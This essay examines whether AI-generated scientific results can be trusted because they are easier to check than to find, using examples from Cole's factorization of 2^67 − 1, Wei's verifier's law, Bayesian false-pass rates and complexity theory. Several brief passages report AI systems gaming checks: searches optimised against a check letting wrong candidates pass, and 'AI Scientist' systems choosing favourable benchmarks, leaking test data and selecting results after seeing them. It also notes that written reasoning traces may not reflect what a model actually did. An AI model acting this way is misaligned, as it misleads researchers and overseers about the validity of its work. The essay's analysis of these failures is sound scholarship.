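# Trusting AI-generated scientific results because they are easier to check than to find

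## What it means for a result to be hard to find and easy to check

Some problems take far more work to solve than a proposed solution takes to check. This difference is the checking asymmetry. It matters to science now because AI systems propose proofs, geometric constructions and drug molecules, often by a process that nobody can follow, and some researchers hold that nobody needs to follow it if the proposal passes a good check. The idea is much older than AI, and a hand calculation from 1903 illustrates it.

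On 31 October of that year Frank Nelson Cole, a professor at Columbia University, presented a paper to the American Mathematical Society about the number 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 when written out. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, gave its factors:

2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

The mathematician Eric Temple Bell later told a famous story in which Cole walked to the board at that meeting, silently worked out both sides of the equation by hand, and sat down to applause. Bell said that when he asked Cole in 1911 how long the factors had taken to find, Cole answered "three years of Sundays". The historian Leo Corry advises caution about this story in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, because historians tend to distrust Bell, there seems to be no other source for the three years, and Cole's published paper contains much more than two calculations on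 a blackboard. But Corry does not doubt that the work took a long time.

The paper describes how Cole found the factors of 2^67 − 1. He knew from number theory that any factor must leave a remainder of 1 or 1,207 on division by 1,608. Using this and similar conditions, he searched the first sixteen million whole numbers and found nothing. (The smaller factor is near 194 million.) He then tried to write 2^67 − 1 as a difference of two squares, x^2 − y^2. The product of two odd numbers can always be written this way, where x is half their sum and y is half their difference. A combination of further remainder conditions limited x to numbers of the form 1,323,536,760k + 1,160,932,384, and more sifting left k = 287. That makes x equal to 381,015,982,504 and y equal to 380,822,274,783, and the factors are x − y and x + y.

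To confirm the result, a person only has to multiply a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one, which takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition, and compare the answer with 2^67 − 1. She does not need to know any number theory or trust Cole.

A *search* is the process by which a person, a program or an AI model produces a proposed solution, such as Cole's sifting. A *candidate* is a proposed solution that nobody has checked yet, such as the pair of factors before anyone multiplied them. A *check* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate, such as multiplying the factors. A *certificate* is extra data that comes with an answer and lets anyone confirm it quickly. For the question "is 2^67 − 1 prime?", the answer is "no", and the two factors are its certificate.

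An answer without a certificate is harder to check, as the earlier history of 2^67 − 1 shows. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents n for which he said 2^n − 1 was prime, including 67. In 1876 Édouard Lucas published a way to test whether a number is prime without looking for its factors. He later announced that his calculations indicated that both 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 were composite, meaning that each had smaller factors. Cole pointed out that Lucas's method gives no means of finding those factors, so a doubter could only repeat the long computation. For a larger number, 2^127 − 1, Lucas worked by moving pawns on a board of 127 by 127 squares, which took him between 170 and 300 hours by the estimate Corry gives. He kept no permanent record of the many partial results and ran the computation only once. Lucas was right about 2^67 − 1, although Corry finds no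 evidence to settle whether he had properly proved it. He was wrong about 2^89 − 1, which R. E. Powers, a railroad employee with a plain calculating machine, found to be prime in 1911.

Cole's multiplication confirms that the two numbers are factors, but not that they are prime. His tables of remainders gave him other grounds for thinking there were exactly two prime factors. John D. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, mentions two kinds of certificate that let a reader quickly confirm that a large number is prime, though producing them takes a lot of computation. He also notes that some optimisation methods output a proof that no better solution exists. Certifying that a problem has no solution is usually harder, because failing to find one may only mean that nobody looked hard enough, but Cook says it is sometimes possible.

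The gap between finding and checking also depends on the methods available. A computer now factors Cole's number in a few seconds, according to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*. Pomerance's *A Tale of Two Sieves* recalls that mathematicians could barely factor a "hard" 20-digit number in 1970, but by 1994 had factored a 129-digit number that an estimate in *Scientific American* had declared safe for 40 quadrillion years. Cole managed 21 digits by hand because he could learn so much about his number's factors in advance from its special form. So "hard to find" often means hard with the methods available at the time. Whether some problems with quickly checkable solutions must stay hard to solve is, roughly, the P versus NP question in complexity theory.

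### How the gap varies from task to task

Factoring is an extreme case. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 blog post that did much to popularize the idea among AI researchers, Jason Wei sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to solve. Sudoku is near the easy-to-check end. A solver may try and abandon many placements, while a checker only has to look through the 27 rows, columns and boxes for a repeated digit. Adding two 900-digit numbers falls in the middle, because a full check has to go through every digit and every carry, which is the same work as doing the addition.

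Other results are easy to propose and hard to check. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can suggest it in a sentence, but finding out whether it improves the health of a general population would take years. He thinks many scientific hypotheses are like this. An essay full of factual claims has the same problem on a smaller scale, since each claim may take longer to look up than to write. Wei cites Brandolini's law, an adage that the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini coined in 2013, which says that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. The factor of ten is a joke, but refuting nonsense often does take more effort. Acting on a proposal before anyone can check it can have grave consequences. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the example of thalidomide, a drug that chemists could synthesise before biologists could establish its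 long-term side effects.

Researchers have measured this gap for some tasks. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) counted how often AI agents called a web-search tool to answer a question and then to check a proposed answer. They drew 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark in which each question describes something obscure through a set of clues. One question asks for a video game from 1992 whose series satisfies four further conditions. An agent has to search through many titles to find the game, but it can check a proposed game by looking up each condition. The model GLM-4.5 needed an average of 75.3 calls to solve a question and 18.0 to check an answer. The gap was smaller on GAIA, a benchmark of more general assistant tasks, at 17.4 calls against 10.6. On a third benchmark, the researchers judged solving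 and checking to be so close in difficulty that they did not use a checker.

Where answers were much harder to find than to check, checking was the better use of effort. GLM-4.5 got 35.7% of the BrowseComp questions right by majority vote over eight attempts. Using about 560 more calls for further attempts raised this to 40.8%, while using about 100 calls to check the existing answers raised it to 45%. These call counts don't measure how reliable the checking was. The checking agent gave each answer a confidence score, and it could give a wrong answer a high score.

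In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 language models on nine benchmarks. They used models to screen answers that the same or other models had produced, then compared the share of correct answers among those accepted with the share among all answers. Screening raised accuracy most on Sudoku, 3SAT logic puzzles and school-level mathematics. It helped less on questions that require general or specialist scientific knowledge. They argue that this is because checking such an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving one. For example, someone who doesn't know the year of a treaty can't tell whether a proposed year is right just by looking at it.

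This result differs from the BrowseComp result, which also involved questions about facts, probably because the BrowseComp agents could search the web, whereas the models that Lu and colleagues tested had to judge from what they had already learned. If so, how hard a result is to check depends on what the checker has available as well as on the task.

### Wei's five properties and the "verifier's law"

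Wei sorted tasks this way to predict which ones AI will learn. He has reinforcement learning in mind, where a model produces many candidates, a check scores them, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that scored high. Without a usable check, there is no score to train on. From this he derives his "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

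He breaks "checkable" down into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are, and does more than pass or fail them.

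Wei's example of a problem with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons. A program can measure any proposed packing in a moment, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon is a slightly better answer, so a search can improve step by step. He describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has worked on problems of this type, as a very clever form of guess-and-check. Cole's problem has the first four properties but lacks the fifth, a graded score, because finding two numbers whose product misses 2^67 − 1 by one doesn't help locate the true factors. Wei concedes that most AI benchmarks also lack a graded score, but answers that averaging pass-or-fail results over many questions produces one. That works for training on a large set of exercises, but it doesn't help with a single open problem.

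Speed, scale and ranking make a check useful for training because they allow many rounds of trial and correction. Only objective truth and low noise affect whether the verdict is right. A quick check that is often wrong would still generate a large amount of training signal, much of it bad. Engineering also cannot supply objective truth where people really disagree. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that on such tasks no deterministic check can be perfectly accurate. If one reader calls an answer right and another calls it wrong, a check that always returns the same verdict on that answer has to contradict one of them.

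"Law" is a strong word for Wei's claim. He offers no scale for ease of training or for checkability, so "proportional" can only mean that the two tend to rise together. His main evidence is that most of the benchmarks AI researchers have proposed are easy to check and that AI has since solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks, and we can't learn much from it about how AI would have done on them. The mechanism is still plausible, and it gives a reason to expect AI to advance faster on tasks that are easy to check than on tasks that are hard to check.

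Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing beforehand. With an answer key, marking a math competition problem is trivial. Reading someone else's code for errors is tedious, but a good set of test cases can quickly screen any number of submissions, as the programming-exercise site LeetCode does. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch soccer players makes it easier to check answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may not be on the list.

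Preparation shifts the work of checking to an earlier stage, where somebody does it once for all later candidates. Unsolved research problems cannot have an answer key, because making one requires the solution. They can still have test cases, but Wei's condition is that these have "ample coverage", and somebody has to judge whether they do. With a certificate, the searcher instead supplies the extra data needed for checking along with the answer, as Cole did with his factors.

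### Four kinds of check

Scientists mostly check an AI system's proposal in one of four ways. A program's score is a number that ordinary code computes from the candidate, such as the size of the outer hexagon in Wei's packing problem. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that confirms each step of a proof written in a formal language. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says the attraction of a proof checker is that it "cannot be flattered". A physical experiment tests a molecule, a material or a hypothesis in a laboratory or, for a medicine, eventually in a clinical trial. In an expert's reading, a specialist judges whether an argument in ordinary prose holds, relying only on her own knowledge and patience.

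## The argument for accepting a result because it passed a check

Multiplying Cole's two factors convinces a reader who knows nothing about Cole. Some researchers want to treat the results of AI systems in the same way. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A candidate has passed a check.
2. The check never accepts a wrong candidate, or does so extremely rarely.
3. The statement that the check tested is the same as the claim that people are asked to accept.
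4. The verdict does not depend on the honesty or competence of whoever, or whatever, produced the candidate.
5. Therefore people have good reason to accept the claim, even if nobody can follow the search that led to it.

Premise 1 only describes an event. The other three are the argument's conditions and can be called soundness (premise 2), match (premise 3) and independence (premise 4).

The argument's conclusion is only that the claim is true. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) calls a finding "verified" if somebody has checked its correctness by methods the community accepts, and "understood" if people in the field can also explain, defend and contest it. Passing a check makes a finding verified at most.

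### Soundness, match and independence

Checking Cole's result by hand is not perfectly sound, because people make mistakes in long multiplication. But a person would accept a wrong pair of factors only if a mistake happened to produce all 21 digits of 2^67 − 1, which is very unlikely. Soundness concerns only what a check accepts, so a check that rejected everything would be perfectly sound but useless. A sound check can also reject correct work, as Lean does when the formal version of a good proof lacks a step. A failed check is therefore often weak evidence that the claim is false.

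A check can work perfectly and still not match the claim. Cole's multiplication, for example, would not support a claim that his factors are prime. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the claim in a paper from the "artefact", which is what a tool runs, and from the tool's verdict. A statistics program can compute a correct result from a different subset of the data than the one the paper describes. The verdict is then correct for the artefact but does not support the claim. Machine-checked proofs can have the same fault.

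If a check is independent of the search, it doesn't matter who did the search. Eigner and colleagues point out that when a small trusted program checks a certificate, an error in the untrusted program that found it can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass. This holds only if the checker works from the candidate alone, so it no longer holds if the searcher also chooses the test, supplies the data or interprets the outcome. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, a loop in which one AI system proposes a hypothesis, picks the experiment, reads the result and evaluates its own conclusion.

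A second system doesn't always provide an independent check, because two AI reviewers may share a base model and two simulations may share assumptions. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) therefore denies that agreement among AI models is independent verification.

Independence adds nothing to a perfectly sound check, because such a check never accepts a wrong candidate, even from a dishonest searcher. It matters when a check is only nearly sound, because the false-pass rate then depends on which wrong candidates come in. A set of software tests that catches almost every accidental bug may miss one that somebody wrote to get past those tests. An AI search that optimises its output against the check can likewise produce wrong candidates that pass, without anyone intending it.

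### Discovery and justification

Earlier thinkers often held that the way a result was found matters to whether we should believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton described methods that were supposed to produce new knowledge and validate it at the same time, so following the right procedure was itself a reason to believe the result. Christiaan Huygens instead held that scientists establish a proposition by comparing its consequences with what they observe. As that approach spread in the nineteenth century, philosophers came to accept that an idea's merit does not depend on how someone arrived at it.

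The standard terms for this come from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Reichenbach wanted to separate the theory of knowledge from psychology. He observed that people's actual thinking is vague, fluctuates and skips steps that a complete argument would need, so he proposed that the theory of knowledge should study a "rational reconstruction", an orderly substitute in which each step supports the next. He used the example of a theorem, calling the way a thinker finds it the *context of discovery* and the way he presents it to the public the *context of justification*.

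Justification in this sense is something people do together. In *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, Richardson notes that Reichenbach often writes of "control", and suggests that he had in mind the German *kontrollieren*, "to check". One of Reichenbach's examples is an engineer who sees an unexpected effect in a vacuum tube. Before believing in it, he checks his wires and batteries and swaps in a tube whose behaviour he already knows. Other people can carry out the same test, whatever led the engineer to try the experiment.

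August Kekulé claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream, and Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident. Chemists and doctors accepted both results because of the evidence that came afterwards.

The argument people now make about AI differs from Reichenbach's: it keeps his separation of discovery from justification but drops the link he kept between them. He held that a rational reconstruction must still correspond to actual thinking, and even called it a better way of thinking, in which people recognise what they really meant. Nobody requires such correspondence of a proof or a construction from an AI model. The check covers only the output, which may correspond to nothing in the model's processing.

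### Opaque models that only make suggestions

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applied Reichenbach's distinction to neural networks. Many philosophers doubted that science could rest on networks whose workings nobody can follow, while many scientists were enthusiastic about the breakthroughs these networks had made possible. Duede thought the philosophers had paid too little attention to how scientists use the networks. He argued that if a network only suggests where to look, and scientists then justify the claim by other means, its opacity does not weaken the justification.

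One of his two cases comes from the mathematics of knots. A knot has several invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however one bends or stretches it. Some are geometric and some algebraic, and mathematicians suspected a connection between the two kinds. A group at DeepMind and several universities trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant, the signature, from a list of geometric ones. The network did much better than chance. The group measured how strongly each input affected its predictions and found that three geometric quantities mattered most. The mathematicians used these to form a conjecture. It agreed with several large datasets, but they constructed counterexamples to it and then proved a modified version. A reader can follow that proof without knowing how the network made its predictions.

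The episode also shows that the suggestion alone, before the proof, gave little reason to believe the result. Anyone who had accepted the first conjecture because the network was accurate and the data agreed would have been wrong.

Duede's other case relies on evidence rather than proof. Geoscientists trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake, and it did better than the commonly used stress measure. They then found that some other stress measures, already familiar from physics, closely reproduced the pattern of its predictions. Researchers could test those measures directly against records of aftershocks. The resulting claim is less certain than a theorem, but its support comes from physics and the records and does not depend on the network's inner workings.

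Duede makes an exception for cases in which scientists treat a network's output as the finding itself, as in protein structure prediction. A biologist who uses a predicted structure without testing it has no separate justification for it, so she has to ask why she should trust the network.

In both of Duede's cases, people justified the results. AI systems now write whole proofs, so the justification can also come from an opaque search. His reasoning still applies if a separate check can test that justification. Eigner and colleagues describe OpenAI's release in October 2026 of more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, in which about 42% of the main results had versions in the proof assistant Lean. For those results, a reader can rely on Lean if the Lean statement matches the claim. For the others, the reader needs an expert's reading or some reason to trust the model that wrote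 them.

### Trusting the method instead

A computer simulation of an epidemic or the climate may run through too many steps for anyone to inspect them all. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that researchers can still be justified in believing its results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. This view, called *computational reliabilism*, adapts the work of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. If a good cup came from a reliable machine, the next cup is more likely to be good than if the first came from an unreliable machine, perhaps by luck.

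A track record is only one of the four sources of reliability that they list:

- Verification and validation: researchers test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results agree with measurements.
- Robustness analysis: they test whether differently built models lead to the same result.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses of the same techniques.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak evidence by itself.

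As an example of robustness, they cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One tracked individual people and the other tracked travel between populations. The predicted timing of the peak was closely matched in the two simulations, but the share of people affected was 5 to 10% higher in the second because it left out much of the detail about who meets whom. The agreement gives some reason to trust the timing, although both models could contain the same mistake.

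Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and warns against inferring reliability directly from an accuracy score. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a network on about 1,850 identity photos to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals" and reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the network was not simply memorising photos. Durán says that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that somebody is a criminal because of her face. Here too the check did not match the claim, because it measured how well the network reproduced the labels on one collection of photos, while the claim was about a link between faces and crime in general.

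Whether to check a result or trust its method depends mostly on whether anyone can check the individual result. A reader who multiplies Cole's factors can ignore his reputation. Lucas gave no factors for the same number, so his readers had to trust his method and his care. A projection of the climate in 2080 is even harder to check, since nobody can compare it with the outcome before acting on it. People have to judge it mostly by the reliability of the model.

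Many cases fall in between. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted about 200 million protein structures, far more than laboratories can test. The tested structures are evidence about the rest, but only for similar tasks. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites an analysis of 74 structures of one family of receptors, proteins that receive signals from outside the cell. AlphaFold 3 got their overall shape right but often misplaced the molecules that bind to them. A biologist designing a drug needs to know about the binding, and a good record on overall shape is little evidence that the binding predictions are right.

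People need a reason to trust even a strong check. A person who accepts a proof because Lean accepted it relies on Lean's software and the hardware running it. Durán and Formanek require that researchers be able to give reasons for trusting whatever procedure they use to establish reliability, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* likewise argues that people responsible for a computational system cannot just assume that its results are correct. Accepting a result because it passed a check therefore still depends on a reliable process, but that process is now the check, which may be simple, old and open to inspection, rather than the search, which may be new and opaque. This is a large improvement when the check is multiplication, but it may be no improvement when the check is another AI model's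 opinion.

### How rare false passes have to be

Premise 2 says that wrong candidates pass "extremely rarely". How rare is rare enough depends on how many of the candidates are true. Let π be the share of candidates that are true, s the share of true candidates that pass, and f the false-pass rate, the share of wrong candidates that pass. Out of N candidates, πN are true and πsN of those pass. The remaining (1 − π)N are wrong, and (1 − π)fN of those pass. Dividing the true passes by all the passes gives the probability that a candidate is true, given that it passed:

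P(true | pass) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a check. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000,000 candidates, of which 10 are true, and the check passes 90% of the true ones. About 9 true candidates then pass, whatever the false-pass rate is. The number of wrong ones that pass varies enormously:

| False-pass rate f | Wrong candidates that pass, on average | Chance that a passing candidate is true |
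|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 47% |
| 10^-7 | 0.1 | 98.9% |
| 10^-9 | 0.001 | 99.99% |

More than 99% of the candidates accepted here are wrong, even though the check catches 999 out of 1,000 wrong candidates. If f, the share of wrong candidates that pass, were 10^-9, almost every accepted candidate would be correct.

How small f must be also depends on π. If only one candidate in a trillion were true, a check with f = 10^-9 would accept about a thousand wrong candidates for every true one. The false-pass rate has to be much smaller than the share of true candidates, which depends on the search. π stops mattering only when f is zero, because then everything that passes is true.

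The number of candidates tried matters too, especially when the searcher publishes only the one that passed. Suppose a system tries 1,000 candidates for an unsolved problem and all of them are wrong. If f is 0.001 and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A reader who doesn't know about the other 999 will be far too impressed by the one that passed. If f is 10^-9, the chance is about one in a million, and she can reasonably ignore the number of attempts. In general, she can ignore such facts about the search only when f is tiny compared with the chance that a candidate is true.

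A false-pass rate f this small is hard to establish by testing. If a check rejects all of n randomly chosen wrong candidates, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on f at about 3/n. Showing that f is below 10^-9 would therefore take about three billion wrong candidates, and they would have to resemble the ones the search will produce later. Confidence in a very low false-pass rate usually has to come from knowing why the check works. For example, people trust multiplication because they know why it gives the right product, which is a better reason than any count of past successes.

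Combining two weaker checks can help if they fail on different candidates. In the example above, two independent checks that each have f = 0.001 and s = 0.9 would let through about one wrong candidate and eight true ones, so a candidate that passed both would have an 89% chance of being true. If the second check accepts exactly the same candidates as the first, the chance stays at 0.9%. Most real pairs of checks probably fall between these extremes. Eigner and colleagues recommend using tools that work on different principles, but caution that even independently developed programs are known to fail in correlated ways.

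### Whether somebody must answer for the search

Human reasoning is opaque too. Nobody can fully recover how a mathematician found a theorem, and her own account may be partly invented. Mo asks why scientists accept opaque reasoning from people but should hesitate to accept it from AI, and answers that people are accountable. Scientists who often give unreliable explanations lose their reputations, those who commit misconduct may be expelled from the profession, and colleagues can question them about their work. An AI agent has no career to lose, and its answers to questions may not reflect how it reached its result.

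Mo therefore proposes "observable workflows" as a technical substitute. Research software would automatically record an AI agent's prompts, outputs and decisions, and which conclusions depended on which data. If the data later changed, the software would flag for review everything that relied on them. People would have to approve the work at certain points, such as the move from exploring ideas to testing a hypothesis.

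There is evidence that such records catch errors. Mo cites Luo and colleagues (2025), who evaluated two open-source "AI Scientist" systems that carry out research and write it up. The faults they found included choosing favourable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, and selecting results after seeing them. A reader of the finished paper could easily miss these faults, and the evaluators needed the logs and code to find them. Selecting results after seeing them is the same problem as the 999 unseen candidates, and a log of every attempt would reveal it.

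*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) makes a related case for examining how an agent reached its answer as well as whether the answer was right. Its method maps an agent's recorded reasoning as a graph and looks for good patterns, such as attempts to refute a hypothesis, and bad ones, such as ignored evidence or unresolved contradictions. This is useful when the final answer is hard to check. However, a written reasoning trace may not reliably show what the model did, for the same reason that its answers to questions may not.

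The reply to Mo's objection is that accountability matters less as the check gets stronger. Reputation and sanctions discourage people from putting forward careless or dishonest claims, which raises π in the formula. Suppose they raise the share of true candidates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. With f = 0.001 and s = 0.9, the chance that a passing candidate is true rises from 0.9% to 47%. With f = 10^-9, it rises only from 99.99% to 99.9999%. Someone reading a clinical study should therefore care a great deal about whether its authors had something to lose by misreporting it, while someone who can check a factorization by multiplying the two factors has almost no reason to care.

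Mo concedes much of this. She says the network's opacity was irrelevant in the knot theory case because a mathematical proof established the result, and she wants observable workflows to play an analogous role in fields without such proofs. The two roles are less alike than "analogous" suggests. A correct proof establishes its theorem, whereas a complete log of a badly designed experiment only helps somebody find out that the experiment was bad. Logs make it easier to check a result and to estimate how much selection went on, but somebody or something still has to check it.

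Even when a check is strong, a person still has to take responsibility for some matters. Whether Lean accepts a proof does not depend on who wrote it, but someone has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. When the claim's wording is ambiguous, Eigner and colleagues leave that decision to the researcher responsible for the claim. Mo proposes that each paper that uses AI name the person responsible for verifying each of the AI's contributions.

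## What complexity theory proves about searching and checking

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, precisely defines the difference in difficulty between finding and checking an answer to a formally stated question. Researchers have proved much about how little computation checking can require, but it is still a conjecture that searching must require a lot.

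### P, NP and 3-SAT

The standard example is a problem known as 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has variables, each of which is true or false, and a list of clauses, each of which offers up to three conditions. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets at least one condition in every clause. Here is a formula with three variables and four clauses:

(x or y or z) and (not-x or not-y or z) and (x or not-y or not-z) and (not-x or y or not-z)

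The answer is yes, because the formula holds when x is true and y and z are false. A person can check this by going through the clauses once. The first and third contain x, the second contains not-y, and the fourth contains not-z. Finding such an assignment by trial and error quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Three variables have 8 assignments, but 100 variables have 2^100, or about 10^30.

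An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. If the right answer is "no", no certificate passes the check. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. For the problem of whether a number has a factor below a given limit, the certificate is such a factor.

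The definition of NP therefore guarantees that checking is easy and sound, but not that searching is hard. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem herself. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP are not in P. Most computer scientists believe it, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), but nobody has proved it.

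3-SAT matters because it is *NP-complete*, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Those problems include searching for mathematical proofs of limited length. For example, whether a formal statement has a proof of at most a million lines is an NP question if the running time may grow with the permitted length of the proof.

A proof that P ≠ NP must rule out every possible fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. A recent journal article claimed to do this, but Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the article's argument falls far short of a proof because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for the problem.

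A proof that P = NP or that P ≠ NP might not settle how hard scientific problems are to solve in practice. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps runs in polynomial time but is useless in practice, so a proof that P = NP might not give anyone a usable method. A proof that P ≠ NP would concern the worst cases, and the cases that scientists care about might still be easy. The argument for accepting a checked result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. If somebody found a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, an assignment that satisfies every clause would be easier to find but just as convincing.

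### Showing that no solution exists

Each clause in the formula above rules out exactly one of the eight assignments. The first, for example, rules out making all three variables false. Adding four more clauses to rule out the remaining four assignments would leave the formula with no solution. A reader can confirm this by checking all eight assignments, but a formula with 100 variables has too many assignments to check, and no known kind of short certificate works for every unsatisfiable formula.

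The class co-NP contains the problems in which a "no" answer has a short certificate. One example is "Is this formula unsatisfiable?", where a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no". Most experts expect that some problems in co-NP have no short certificates for "yes". This is also unproved, and proving it would be at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, NP and co-NP would be the same class.

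Claims that something is the best possible are also hard to check, as the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden shows. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts that Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units on 18 March 2003. Anyone with the map data could add up its length. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units too long, or less than a hundredth of one percent. They finished proving that his route was the shortest on 20 May 2004, fourteen months after he found it, using the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine.

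A route of a given length is a certificate that the shortest route is no longer than that. The claim that no shorter route exists covers every other route, and the evidence for it here took far more work than checking the route did. The article therefore recommends that routing software report a lower bound along with its best route, or state that it has none. The same advice would suit an AI system that reports a record-breaking construction, because measuring the construction shows only that it beats the old record.

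### Certificates for primes and for linear programmes

Some claims that appear to need an exhaustive search do have short certificates. A number N is prime if no smaller number except 1 divides it, so confirming it seems to require trying many divisors. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate. It consists of a number a and the prime factors of N − 1, and the checker confirms two things:

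1. a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by N.
2. For each prime factor q of N − 1, a^((N−1)/q) does not leave remainder 1.

Only a prime N can pass both tests. For N = 31, the certificate is a = 3 with 30 = 2 × 3 × 5. The power 3^30 leaves remainder 1 on division by 31, while 3^15, 3^10 and 3^6 leave remainders 30, 25 and 16. The checker must also confirm that the listed factors of N − 1 are prime. Each factor therefore comes with its own certificate, and so on down to 2, in a chain that Pratt showed stays short.

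Such a certificate could confirm that Cole's factors are prime, which his multiplication did not show. His smaller factor, 193,707,721, is one more than 2^3 × 3^3 × 5 × 67 × 2,677, so only the number a is missing. For much larger primes, the hard part of making a certificate is factoring N − 1, but checking the certificate takes only multiplication.

The second case is linear programming, which means making some total as large as possible within limits, where everything is a sum of quantities times fixed numbers. Suppose a workshop earns 3 for each unit of product x and 5 for each unit of product y. It has 4 hours of machine time and 6 hours of labour, which give the limits x + y ≤ 4 and x + 3y ≤ 6. Making 3 units of x and 1 of y earns 14. To show that no plan earns more, double the first limit and add the second:

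2(x + y) + (x + 3y) ≤ 2 × 4 + 6, which is 3x + 5y ≤ 14

The left side is the workshop's earnings, so the multipliers 2 and 1 are a certificate that 14 is the best possible. A reader can check it without knowing how anyone found the plan or the multipliers. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees such multipliers whenever a best plan exists. Cook remarks that a powerful computer may have found such a solution, but a phone could verify it. The guarantee fails if the quantities must be whole numbers, as in the Swedish problem, where a route either uses a road or doesn't. Multipliers still give a lower bound on the route's length, but the best route may be longer than that bound.

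Both of these problems turned out to be in P. Leonid Khachiyan gave a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming in 1979, and Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena gave one for testing primes in 2002. So when every "yes" and every "no" has a short certificate, the problem may have a fast algorithm that nobody has found yet. Factoring may be an exception. A number's complete factorization, with Pratt's certificates that the factors are prime, proves whether the number has a factor below a given limit. Both answers therefore have short certificates, yet nobody has published a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for ordinary computers.

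### A random check of a matrix product

A certificate isn't always necessary. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the product of two matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method of multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n^3 multiplications. Suppose an untrusted program outputs C as the product of A and B. The checker picks a column r of n random entries, each 0 or 1, multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. Each of these three products takes about n^2 operations, because r is a single column.

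If C is correct, the two columns always agree. If C is wrong, they disagree with probability at least one half. The reason is that a wrong C differs from the true product in at least one entry, say in column j. Once the other entries of r are fixed, at most one of the two possible values of its j-th entry can hide the difference in that row. For example:

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
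- The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).
- The reported C has 51 in place of 50.

The columns r = (0, 1) and r = (1, 1) expose this error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it.

Thirty independent rounds bring the chance of a false pass below one in a billion. With 10,000 rows, that takes about 9 billion operations, against a trillion for the school method. The false-pass rate f from the Bayes formula has a proved upper limit here, so it doesn't have to be estimated by running the check on billions of wrong tables. The limit holds for every wrong C, including one an opponent designed to pass, because the chance comes from the checker's random choice of r. It fails if the opponent can see r before settling on C.

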